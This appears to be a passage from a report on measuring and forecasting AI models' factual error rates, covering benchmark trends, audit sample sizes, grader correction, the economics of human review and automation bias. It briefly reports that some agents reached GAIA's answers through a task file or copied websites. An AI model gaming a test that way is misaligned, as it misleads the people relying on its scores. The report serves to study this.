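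The score has risen slowly partly because robustness, which makes up a third of the average, had little room to improve. It was 0.92 out of 1 for the least reliable agent on the tracker and 0.94 for the most reliable. Confidence improved far more, from 0.43 for the lowest-ranked agent to 0.81 for the highest. The separate results are therefore more useful than the comparison with accuracy, because they show what has and hasn't improved.

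Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, the ability to give successful tasks more confidence than failed ones, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the 20% that failed. The most accurate agent on the tracker came close to this, completing 80% of the tasks with a discrimination score of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

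Unless a model's discrimination improves, meaning its ability to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones, developers can reduce wrong answers only by having it withhold many correct ones too. The closed-book results are more encouraging, because most of the answers that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld would have been wrong. Researchers at Princeton also found in September 2025 that GPT-5 guessed less than o3 on AssistantBench, a test of web research, and was right more often when it answered. How well a model recognises its own errors seems to depend heavily on the task.

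The Princeton series has had its own breaks. For outcome consistency, the original formula gave zero to any task whose five runs didn't all agree. The corrected one is

consistency = (2 × success rate − 1)²

so a task that succeeds four times out of five now scores 0.36. The researchers also found that some agents could reach GAIA's answers, in a task file or on websites that copied the benchmark, and blocked those routes. Rabanser and colleagues caution that they used only two benchmarks and one agent program for each. Most of the tasks also involve more than stating facts, so the results are a guide to how reliability develops, and can't supply a factual error rate.

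### A forecast to December 2027

On Artificial Analysis's v1.1 board, the highest accuracy in early November 2026 was 68% and the highest net score was 54. The record accuracy had been rising by about 0.05 in log-odds per month. After thirteen more months, it would reach 81% at that pace, or 75% at half that pace.

The slower figure deserves considerable weight because some of the recent growth in recorded accuracy comes from a change of grader rather than greater knowledge. Fable 5's launch scores in June, a net score of 40 and a hallucination rate of 55%, imply an accuracy of about 61%, but the same model scored 65% after the grader changed in August. The ranges below combine the fitted trends with judgement, and each should contain the result about four times in five.

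| Quantity | Latest figure | Forecast range |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1, December 2027 | 68% | 70% to 85% |
| Highest net score on the same test | 54 | 58 to 78 |
| Wrong-answer rate of a developer's next flagship model | The current model's rate | 0.5 to 2.1 times that rate |
| Lowest failure rate on HalluHard with web search, December 2027 | 30%, for a 2025 model | 10% to 25% |

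The HalluHard range is the weakest because it relies on one change of model, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, and on the assumption that progress with search has been similar. The test's automatic grader also disagreed with people on 12% of its decisions about content, so a failure rate near 10% would be hard to measure.

For the most accurate model, a central forecast of 77% leaves 23% of questions without a correct answer. How many of those become wrong answers depends on the developer's choice about abstention:

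| Scenario | Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) | Wrong-answer rate | Error rate among attempts | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, like Gemini 4 Carbon | 10% | 2% | 3% | 40% |
| Mixed, like GPT-6 Astra | 50% | 12% | 13% | 40% |
| Guesses almost always, like GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 21% | 21% | 20% |

The probabilities are judgements, weighted towards more cautious models because Google and OpenAI both cut hallucination rates sharply in 2026 and Artificial Analysis now rewards a low hallucination rate in its main index. The example question above has about a 12% chance of a yes, which is the chance that accuracy reaches 80% (about 30%) multiplied by the chance that the model is cautious (40%). The chance of a yes is higher if developers find it easier to train caution into a more knowledgeable model.

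The wrong-answer rate won't fall at every release. If a developer replaces its flagship model four times in a year and each replacement has an even chance of raising the rate, the chance of at least one rise is 94%.

If the questions or the grader changed, the forecast could no longer be checked. Artificial Analysis changed both in 2026, and another change is likely enough that a forecaster should save several models' scores under the current version. Leaked questions would be worse, since they would raise accuracy without any gain in knowledge.

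A big jump in model size or training methods could push accuracy above 85%. Gemini 3 Pro was 17 points more accurate than its predecessor, and the same gain from 68% would reach 85%, the top of the range, in one release. Record accuracy could also stall near 68% if the leading developers all trained their models to be as cautious as Argon, or if they released fewer models. If the models became that cautious, wrong answers would fall sharply even though the accuracy forecast failed, and people would have to look up more answers themselves.

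## Measuring the error rate in one's own work

The forecasts above apply to public tests, not to an organisation's own work. To find out how often a model is wrong there, the organisation has to have experts check a random sample of the model's answers. The sample usually has to be bigger than people expect. To show that fewer than 1% of answers are wrong, the experts would have to check about 300 answers and find no errors.

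### Why a public score does not transfer

A public test has its own questions, source documents, prompts and definition of a serious mistake. The mix of questions alone can change a score a lot, as in the earlier example of the specialist law office. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites results in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another.

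Many tests are also hard on purpose. Zhao compares them to debugging, where engineers look for as many faults as they can, including faults that users rarely encounter. In a study of IBM software, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

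Even a published error rate for a similar kind of document may not apply. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* describes an audit at a Japanese hospital and warns against comparing its results directly with a published hallucination rate of 1.47%. That rate came from GPT-4 summarising English transcripts of primary care visits, whereas the hospital's system wrote Japanese discharge summaries from patient records. The researchers also had no access to the underlying model's version or settings, so they couldn't have looked up its public scores.

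The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, although two of them top Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. A buyer who relied on the index would have expected better. These tasks involve much more than getting facts right, so the missing 35% is not a factual error rate. OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT conversations and Full Fact's daily questions are closer to ordinary use, but still not close to any one organisation's use.

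### Defining errors and drawing the sample

An audit starts with a written definition of an error, a scale of severity, and a decision on whether to count claims, answers or whole documents. Zhao gives the example of a model that handles billing disputes and counts by conversation. Serious failures include wrong billing advice, revealing private account details and falsely reporting that a dispute is settled. The company accepts the model only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations contain a serious failure. That would take about 120 conversations without one. (The 2.5% is an illustration, not a recommended standard.)

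Severity needs to be measured separately from the error rate, because a model can make fewer errors without those errors being any less dangerous. *From algorithms to operating room* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions from China's exam for attending anaesthesiologists. On the Chinese version, GPT-3.5 got 47% wrong and GPT-4 got 32% wrong, but more than half of each model's errors carried a high clinical risk.

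The cases should come from a log of real requests, picked at random. Complaints are no substitute, because users report only the errors they notice. It helps to sort the log by risk first, with questions about deadlines or drug doses in one group and routine ones in another, and to sample at random within each group. Suppose high-risk requests make up 10% of the work. An auditor checks 300 from each group and finds 12 errors in the high-risk group and 3 in the routine one. Weighting each rate by its share of the work gives

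overall error rate = 0.10 × 4% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.3%

Dividing the 15 errors by the 600 cases gives 2.5%. This is not a reliable estimate of the overall error rate, because high-risk requests are half of the sample but only a tenth of the work.

### Grading without knowing the source

The experts should open the cited sources, and they shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or how any automatic grader scored it. At least two should grade each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements.

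One grader is not enough because experts often disagree. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study of 28 people who graded computing students' work with a shared scoring guide. The graders barely agreed with one another, and they were inconsistent even when they graded the same work again. *Evaluation of performance of generative large language models for stroke care* found that the scores for nearly all the models it compared depended significantly on which doctor gave them. If one expert grades the old model and another grades the new one, a difference in scores may come from the experts rather than the models.

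Experts also miss errors. An auditor can estimate how many by planting known errors among the cases. If the experts catch 80% of the planted errors and probably do as well on real ones, then an upper limit of 1% on the rate of errors they find implies an upper limit of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25% on the actual error rate.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the experts check *n* independent cases and find no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

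(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 300 cases contain no errors, the upper limit on the true error rate is 1%, and if 3,000 contain none, it is 0.1%. When there are some errors, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson limit, the highest true rate at which this few errors would still happen 5% of the time. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) includes a short proof that the true rate is at or below this limit with at least the stated confidence.

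| Errors found | 95% upper limit | Limit with 300 cases | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 1.0% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 1.6% | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 2.1% | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ n | 3.5% | 1,050 | 10,500 |

A good model can easily fail the smallest of these audits, which requires 300 cases without an error. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass 74% of the time, compared with 97% for an audit of 630 cases that allows two errors. The risk of a good model failing matters most when an organisation requires a model to pass the audit before reducing human checks.

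The auditor has to fix the plan in advance. An auditor who started with 300 cases, then extended the sample to 475 after one error and to 630 after two, would pass a model with a true error rate of 1% about 9% of the time, instead of 5%.

All of these limits assume that one case tells nothing about the next. Suppose the 300 answers come from 60 documents, with five questions on each. If the model misreads a table, it may get all five wrong. A standard correction divides the number of answers by

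1 + (answers per document − 1) × correlation

With a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 2.2, so the 300 answers are equivalent to about 136 independent ones and the upper limit rises from 1% to 2.2%. But the correlation can't be estimated from a sample with no errors, so the cautious choice is to count documents instead of answers. With 60 error-free documents, the upper limit is 5%. The same treatment is needed for answers that share a prompt template and, Zhao adds, for those that share a user, a conversation or a set of search results.

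### Correcting for an automatic grader

An organisation that wants thousands of graded answers will probably need a language model to grade most of them. The share it flags as wrong isn't the error rate, because it misses some errors and flags some correct answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both with a formula from 1978 that also applies to medical screening tests. For error rates it is

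true error rate = (share flagged + share of correct answers cleared − 1) ÷ (share of errors caught + share of correct answers cleared − 1)

If the grader flags 8% of answers, catches 80% of errors and clears 97% of correct answers, the estimate is

(0.08 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.77 = 6.5%

If 65 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a grader flags 52 of those along with 28 of the 935 correct ones, it flags 80 answers, or 8%. That is higher than the true error rate of 6.5%, but the same grader would flag too few answers if the true rate were above 13%.

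The 80% and the 97% are also estimates, taken from a calibration set of answers that both the experts and the grader have judged. If the grader reads 2,000 answers and the calibration set has 100 wrong answers and 200 correct ones, the interval Lee and colleagues recommend runs from 2.5% to 9.6%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, because 3% of 200 is only six answers. With 1,000 correct answers in the calibration set, the interval narrows to between 4.4% and 8.7%. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten answers of each kind and using the results to decide which kind the experts should label next.

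The correction works badly when errors are rare, for the same reason as on Vectara's original documents. If only 1% of answers were wrong, about four in five of this grader's flags would be false alarms, so experts would have to check the flagged answers and a sample of the cleared ones.

A new model also needs a new calibration set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against sharing one between models by default. Suppose that after an upgrade the grader flags 6% of answers instead of 8%. With the old calibration, the estimated error rate falls from 6.5% to 3.9%. But if the new model's mistakes are subtler and the grader catches only 60% of them, the true rate is 5.3%, and the real improvement is less than half the estimated one.

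### Repeating and rewording questions

A single correct answer doesn't show that a model will be right next time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested this at Google with 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they got every variant right on all four tries in 86% of families.

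If each try were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right with a probability of

0.97¹⁶ = 61%

The actual figure of 86% is higher because the errors cluster. About 3% of all answers were wrong, and all of the errors were in the 14% of families that failed, so roughly one in five answers in those families was wrong. Someone who tried one such prompt once would usually see a correct answer and move on.

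Few offices should expect the same figures, because the researchers kept only starting prompts that at least one of five models had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole families of prompts instead of single prompts, which accounts for the similarity between variants.

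The gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time can be wider on professional tasks. Across 17 engineering tasks in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had, on average, a 96.5% chance of solving a task at least once in three tries and a 77.1% chance of solving it all three times.

Asking a model the same question several times reveals only the errors it makes inconsistently. Two models could each be wrong on 10% of answers, one because it always misses the same tenth of the questions and the other because it has a 10% chance of error on every question. Over three runs, the second would give both right and wrong answers to 27% of the questions, while the first would never vary. In *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers*, DeepSeek was wrong on all three runs of an English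 question about how much fluid to flush in after a dose of epinephrine, but right on all three runs in Chinese. ChatGPT was right every time in English and wrong in two of three runs in Chinese.

Rewording can therefore catch errors that repetition misses. Small changes in layout can matter too. Zhao cites a study in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. The new wordings must leave the correct answer unchanged, and they should be ones that staff use, which can be found in the request log. An auditor might run each of 100 cases three times as written and once in each of three other wordings. That produces 600 answers, but *n* in the 3 ÷ *n* rule is still 100.

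### A stroke-care test on two generations of models

Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues (2026), in *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation*, ran the same clinical test on nine models in October 2025 and nine newer ones in June 2026. Each model played the doctor in ten invented cases, with a neurosurgeon playing the patient, in Japanese. The model could ask up to 20 questions, then proposed tests and treatments one at a time. The researchers counted hallucinations separately from critical mistakes, which they defined as errors that could directly threaten the patient's life.

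| Change of model | Overall score | Hallucinations | Critical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 60.5% to 75.5% | 2 to 0 | 1 to 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 58.9% to 63.7% | 3 to 1 | 1 to 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 to V4-Pro | 48.3% to 64.3% | 1 to 0 | 1 to 1 |
| Kimi K2 to K2.6 | 32.2% to 52.0% | 4 to 2 | 3 to 1 |
| All nine models in each period | 48.7% to 69.5% | 27 to 6 | 14 to 3 |

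The average score rose by 21 points between the two groups but by only 14 points across the four pairs. This is partly because the June group included two Claude models, which came first and second, and the October group had none.

The kind of error also changed. Typing errors fell from 41 to 4, and cases in which a model got stuck in a loop or answered its own questions fell from 13 to none. Five of the critical mistakes in October involved giving t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots, without first checking laboratory results or blood sugar. No model did that in June. But two models in each period proposed the Western dose of t-PA instead of the Japanese one. That mistake is harder to spot than a typing error or a skipped test, because doctors do use that dose elsewhere.

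Hallucinations and critical mistakes both fell by nearly 80%, so the improvement went beyond errors that are easy to see. But for a single model, you can infer little about one count from the other. OpenAI's o3 had nine hallucinations, the most of any model, but no critical mistakes. DeepSeek V4-Pro had no hallucinations but chose emergency surgery for a patient who had little need for it. A hospital that tracked only hallucinations would have rated DeepSeek safer than o3.

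Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the only models to meet the safety threshold that Masuda and colleagues had set beforehand, a score of at least 80% with no critical mistakes. The evidence for those passes is weak because the neurosurgeon who played the patient also graded the answers and knew which model was answering, and each model saw each case only once. Even if the ten cases were a random sample of stroke patients, making no critical mistakes in all ten would show only that the rate of critical mistakes is below 26%.

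## When an error rate justifies relying on the answer

An organisation that knows how often a model is wrong on the organisation's own tasks can use the answers unchecked, have someone check them, or give the work to a person instead. Checking is worth paying for when it costs less than the losses it prevents. If a check costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, and each error costs $500, checking is worth paying for when more than 1.25% of answers are wrong. The 80% is the least certain of these figures. In several experiments, people checking AI output caught fewer than half of the errors.

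### Comparing the three choices

Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *L* the average loss from an error, *c* the cost of checking one answer and *d* the share of errors the check catches. A person who does the work from scratch costs *h* per answer and gets a share *p* wrong. The average cost per answer, leaving out the small cost of running the model, is

unchecked: e × L

checked: c + e × (1 − d) × L

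done by a person: h + p × L

Checking is cheaper than using the answers unchecked when

c < e × d × L, or e > c ÷ (d × L)

With the figures above, the threshold is 5 ÷ (0.8 × 500) = 1.25%.

If a wrong answer loses $500 and the model is wrong 4% of the time, an unchecked answer costs $20 on average. A $5 check that catches 80% of errors lowers that to $9. A person who charges $40 and gets 1% wrong costs $45. The checked model is cheaper than the person however large the loss, because only 0.8% of its answers are still wrong after checking. If the model were wrong 10% of the time, 2% of its answers would still be wrong after checking, and the person would be cheaper for any loss above $3,500.

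Manufacturers use a similar rule for incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes the statistician W. Edwards Deming's all-or-none rule, under which the cheapest policy, in certain conditions, is to inspect either every part or none. Baudin (2017) gives the failure rate above which inspecting every part is cheaper as the cost of an inspection divided by the cost of a failure. This is the same as the threshold above if the check catches every error. Checking half of the answers gives half the saving, or half the waste, of checking them all. Below the threshold, checking a sample can still show whether the error rate has changed.

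### From a draft email to a drug dose

The costs in this table are illustrations, but they show how far the threshold can move.

| Output | Cost of a check | Errors caught | Loss per error | Check if more than this share is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft email to a colleague | $1 | 80% | $10 | 12.5% |
| Fact in a news story | $8 | 80% | $2,000 | 0.5% |
| Citation in a court filing | $15 | 95% | $10,000 | 0.16% |
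| Drug dose | $3 | 90% | $100,000 | 0.003% |

The lower the threshold, the harder it is to prove that a model has met it. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule for audits, a newsroom would need 600 error-free cases, a law firm about 1,900 and a hospital about 90,000. Since a hospital can't show that its model meets the threshold, it will keep checking doses even if the model is good enough.

An average loss can also hide a rare disaster. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 errors are harmless and one costs $500,000. The average is still $500, so the threshold is still 1.25%. But an office that reviewed its last 300 errors would have a 74% chance of finding only harmless ones. With 100 errors a year, it would lose at least $500,000 in about one year out of ten and nothing in the rest.

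*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Scale AI's method for deciding whether an AI agent is ready for use, allows for this with an optional limit on risk. The limit can be set on Conditional Value at Risk, the average loss in the worst cases. In the worst tenth of years, the office above loses $500,000 on average, compared with about $59,000 if every error costs $500. The method first rules out any policy that breaks the limit, then picks the cheapest of the rest. That order suits irreversible harm, such as a patient's death, because savings elsewhere can't make up for it.

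### Long documents and shared mistakes

The longer a document is, the lower the error rate per claim has to be. At 1% per claim, a document with 40 independent claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate would have to be about 0.13% or less.

Errors in long tasks are often not independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes contamination, in which an agent keeps a wrong result and reuses it, and cascades, in which one error influences several later ones. It treats both as separate from the effect of length alone. If a wrong accident date in a legal memo leads to four more errors, catching it early prevents five losses, and the error rate that justifies checking the date falls from 1.25% to 0.25%. A reviewer with little time should start with the facts on which the rest of the document depends.

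The same mistake can also reach many users at once. Suppose 1,000 clinics ask the same question and each has a 1% chance of a wrong answer. On average, ten clinics will get a wrong answer. If their errors are independent, the number will nearly always be between 3 and 18. If they all use one model that always gives the same answer, there is a 99% chance that none is misled and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. The expected harm to each clinic is the same in both cases, but the second is far more worrying for a health ministry.

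Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models shared wrong answers more often. In a hiring simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each firm had ranked them at random. Some of that gap is legitimate, since several models may correctly rate the same applicant as unqualified.

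Majority votes have the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Giving weaker models equal weight probably also lowered the vote's accuracy.

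A second model can still be a useful check if a person looks at the disagreements. Suppose the second model is wrong on 60% of the questions the first model gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer in 87% of those cases. It then agrees with 52% of the first model's errors and disagrees with the rest, so a person would see 48% of them. That check may be well worth a few cents per answer, but agreement between the two models doesn't prove an answer correct.

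### The price of an abstention

When a model abstains, someone else has to do the work. The expected loss from an abstention is therefore *h* plus the expected loss from that person's errors. Including this when comparing two models can determine which has the lower expected loss if used unchecked.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon had nearly equal net scores on AA-Omniscience v1.1, but Fable gave more wrong answers and Argon left more questions without a full answer. Ignoring the person's errors, the two cost the same when

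(22.1% − 2.2%) × L = (49.5% − 9.5%) × h, which gives L = 2h

If looking up an answer costs $20, Argon is cheaper whenever a wrong answer costs more than $40. A scoring rule with a confidence threshold sets the same trade-off for the model, but here the office's own costs are the penalty.

Unwanted output also takes up staff time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 healthcare workers in New York used 19.4% of the replies an AI system drafted for them. The system also wrote drafts for messages that nobody answered, which made up 80% of the total. Even when drafts help, they may save little time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds per reply. If finding and fixing errors takes longer than that, the draft takes more time than it saves.

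### How often reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

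Doctors reviewing AI-written text also miss many errors. In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors did not adequately address the errors, and that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe. All but one sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics.

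If 14 of 20 reviewers miss an error, *d* is 30% and the threshold for a $5 check rises from 1.25% to 3.3%. Fewer checks are then justified under the formula because each check is less likely to catch an error, even though errors do as much damage as before.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short Python programs with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions, yet participants missed 43 of the 71 hidden defects. After 34 of those 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, so time spent was a better sign than confidence that they had really checked the code.

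Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each diagnosed six invented cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. Doctors whose suggestions were all correct scored 84.9%, and those who had errors in three of the six scored 73.3%. If correct suggestions helped both groups equally, each faulty one lowered the score on its case by about 23 points.

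Warning people about AI errors or paying them for correct answers reduces the harm from wrong advice only a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an easy classification task in which, on the cases the AI got wrong, people made errors 4% of the time when working alone, 35% when they saw the AI's advice, and 32% when they were also warned. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study in which access to a model that was usually wrong cut accuracy from 27% to 9%. Paying people for correct answers raised it only to 16%.

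Some studies find much less automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people identified an aeroplane before they saw any advice. Members of the public then switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time, and people at West Point, the US military academy, did so 3.9% of the time. Committing to an answer first may have reduced this bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the other nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. However, Biro's doctors were also doing a familiar task.

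People are also less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when correcting it takes extra work, according to an experiment with 2,784 people cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But *For the record* cites a study in which review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. Errors were so common in those notes that a reviewer would have expected to find one.

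### When errors become rare

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. After many images without a target, people gave up searching sooner.

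If reviewers of AI output behave the same way, a much better model may barely reduce the errors that get past them. Suppose the model's error rate falls from 10% to 2% while reviewers' misses rise from 7% to 30%. The residual error rates are

older model: 10% × 7% = 0.7%

newer model: 2% × 30% = 0.6%

This example is too pessimistic, because it applies miss rates from searches in which a target appeared 50% or 1% of the time to error rates of 10% and 2%. Fleck and Mitroff tested the rates in between, with 20 people looking for tools among everyday objects. Half of them could press a key to correct their previous answer.

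| Images with a target | Missed, no correction | Residual rate | Missed, with correction | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5.0% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 19% | 1.9% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.6% | 10% | 0.2% |

A fall in errors from 10% to 2% cuts the residual rate by two thirds without corrections and by the full 80% with them. In many of the misses, people had seen the tool but pressed the wrong key too quickly.

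Someone reviewing a memo has minutes instead of seconds and can go back, so such slips should matter less, but a correction key doesn't fix misjudgements. Fleck and Mitroff cite a radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. The effect may be strongest for the rarest errors. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players in a search game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

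The coding experiment found something similar. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Just six people did those 11 tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Planted errors, software and aimed review

One remedy is to plant known errors among the real work. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. The students got better at finding the real targets when 50 displays with known targets and feedback were added to 250 real ones. Later experiments showed that the benefit was largely limited to targets resembling the planted ones, so a law firm that planted only invented cases shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at spotting real cases that are misquoted. Airports already insert images of weapons into baggage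 scans, mainly to train and monitor staff.

Suppose 1,000 answers contain 20 errors. Adding 89 answers with planted errors raises the share of faulty answers to 10%. If the share of errors that reviewers miss then falls from 31% to 19%, as in Fleck and Mitroff's figures, they catch 2.4 more real errors. Checking the planted answers at $5 each costs $445, or about $185 for each extra error caught. That is worth paying when an error costs $500, provided someone removes every planted error afterwards. But planting errors may work no better than adding a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found it no more sensitive than having two people screen each case.

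Software doesn't get bored, and it can look up every citation in a filing, including the kind of invented reference that journal reviewers let through. But it finds only what it can test for. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an AI agent system whose 4,286 automated tests all passed during most of its silent failures. A person using the product for 30 minutes a week found more of these failures than the tests did. Software also removes the easy errors first, so the errors left for human reviewers are rarer and harder to see.

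Language models can act as reviewers too, but false alarms add to the cost. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), model reviewers caught at least 99% of planted errors when they were given the evidence. When they also saw a detailed record of how the work was done, they rejected 21 percentage points more of the correct work. If redoing a rejected answer costs $20, these extra rejections add about $4.20 to each check, which would raise the threshold for a $5 check from 1.25% to 2.3%.

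The most promising remedy is to send reviewers the answers most likely to be wrong, which saves time and makes errors more common among the answers they read. If a model's confidence scores pick out 150 of the 1,000 answers, and those contain 14 of the 20 errors, the error rate among them is 9%. Reviewers might then miss about 19% of those errors, as in the tool search at 10% prevalence.

| Policy | Cost of checks | Errors left | Total cost at $500 per error |
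|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | 20 | $10,000 |
| Check all 1,000 | $5,000 | 6.2 | $8,100 |
| Check the 150 flagged | $750 | 8.7 | $5,080 |

Checking only the flagged answers is the cheapest option here, though it leaves more errors than checking everything. The unflagged answers have an error rate of 0.7%, and reviewers miss 31% of errors, so checking those answers too would save money only if each error cost more than about $1,000.

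How well human review of low-confidence answers works depends on whether the model is less confident when it is wrong. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5% correctly. Reaching 76% accuracy required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, so choosing the slightly more accurate model would have meant about a third more review.

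Some unflagged work still needs review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food-benefit payments. When an AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate. The number rose to 21 when the AI flagged all of those errors, and to 25 when the 60% AI was combined with ordinary review, which doesn't rely on its flags. These results depend on assumed rates of detection and correction.

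### Whether beating people is enough

Human performance is a natural standard for judging a model, since people make serious mistakes too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. In a trial of 58 doctors in Pakistan by LUMS, a university in Lahore, the average diagnostic score was 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources. If results like these hold in practice, refusing to use a model because it is sometimes wrong would harm patients.

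Even uncritical reliance can raise average accuracy. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional AI assistant. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. People who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80% of the time, according to PsyPost. On those figures, access to the assistant helps overall if it is right more than

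15 ÷ (25 + 15) = 37.5%

of the time.

The comparison has to include the person and the model working together, because the pair can do worse than the model alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' reasoning, although the model did well by itself. The comparison also has to cover each kind of error separately. A model may make fewer legal mistakes overall than a junior lawyer but invent far more cases, since lawyers working without AI hardly ever invent them.

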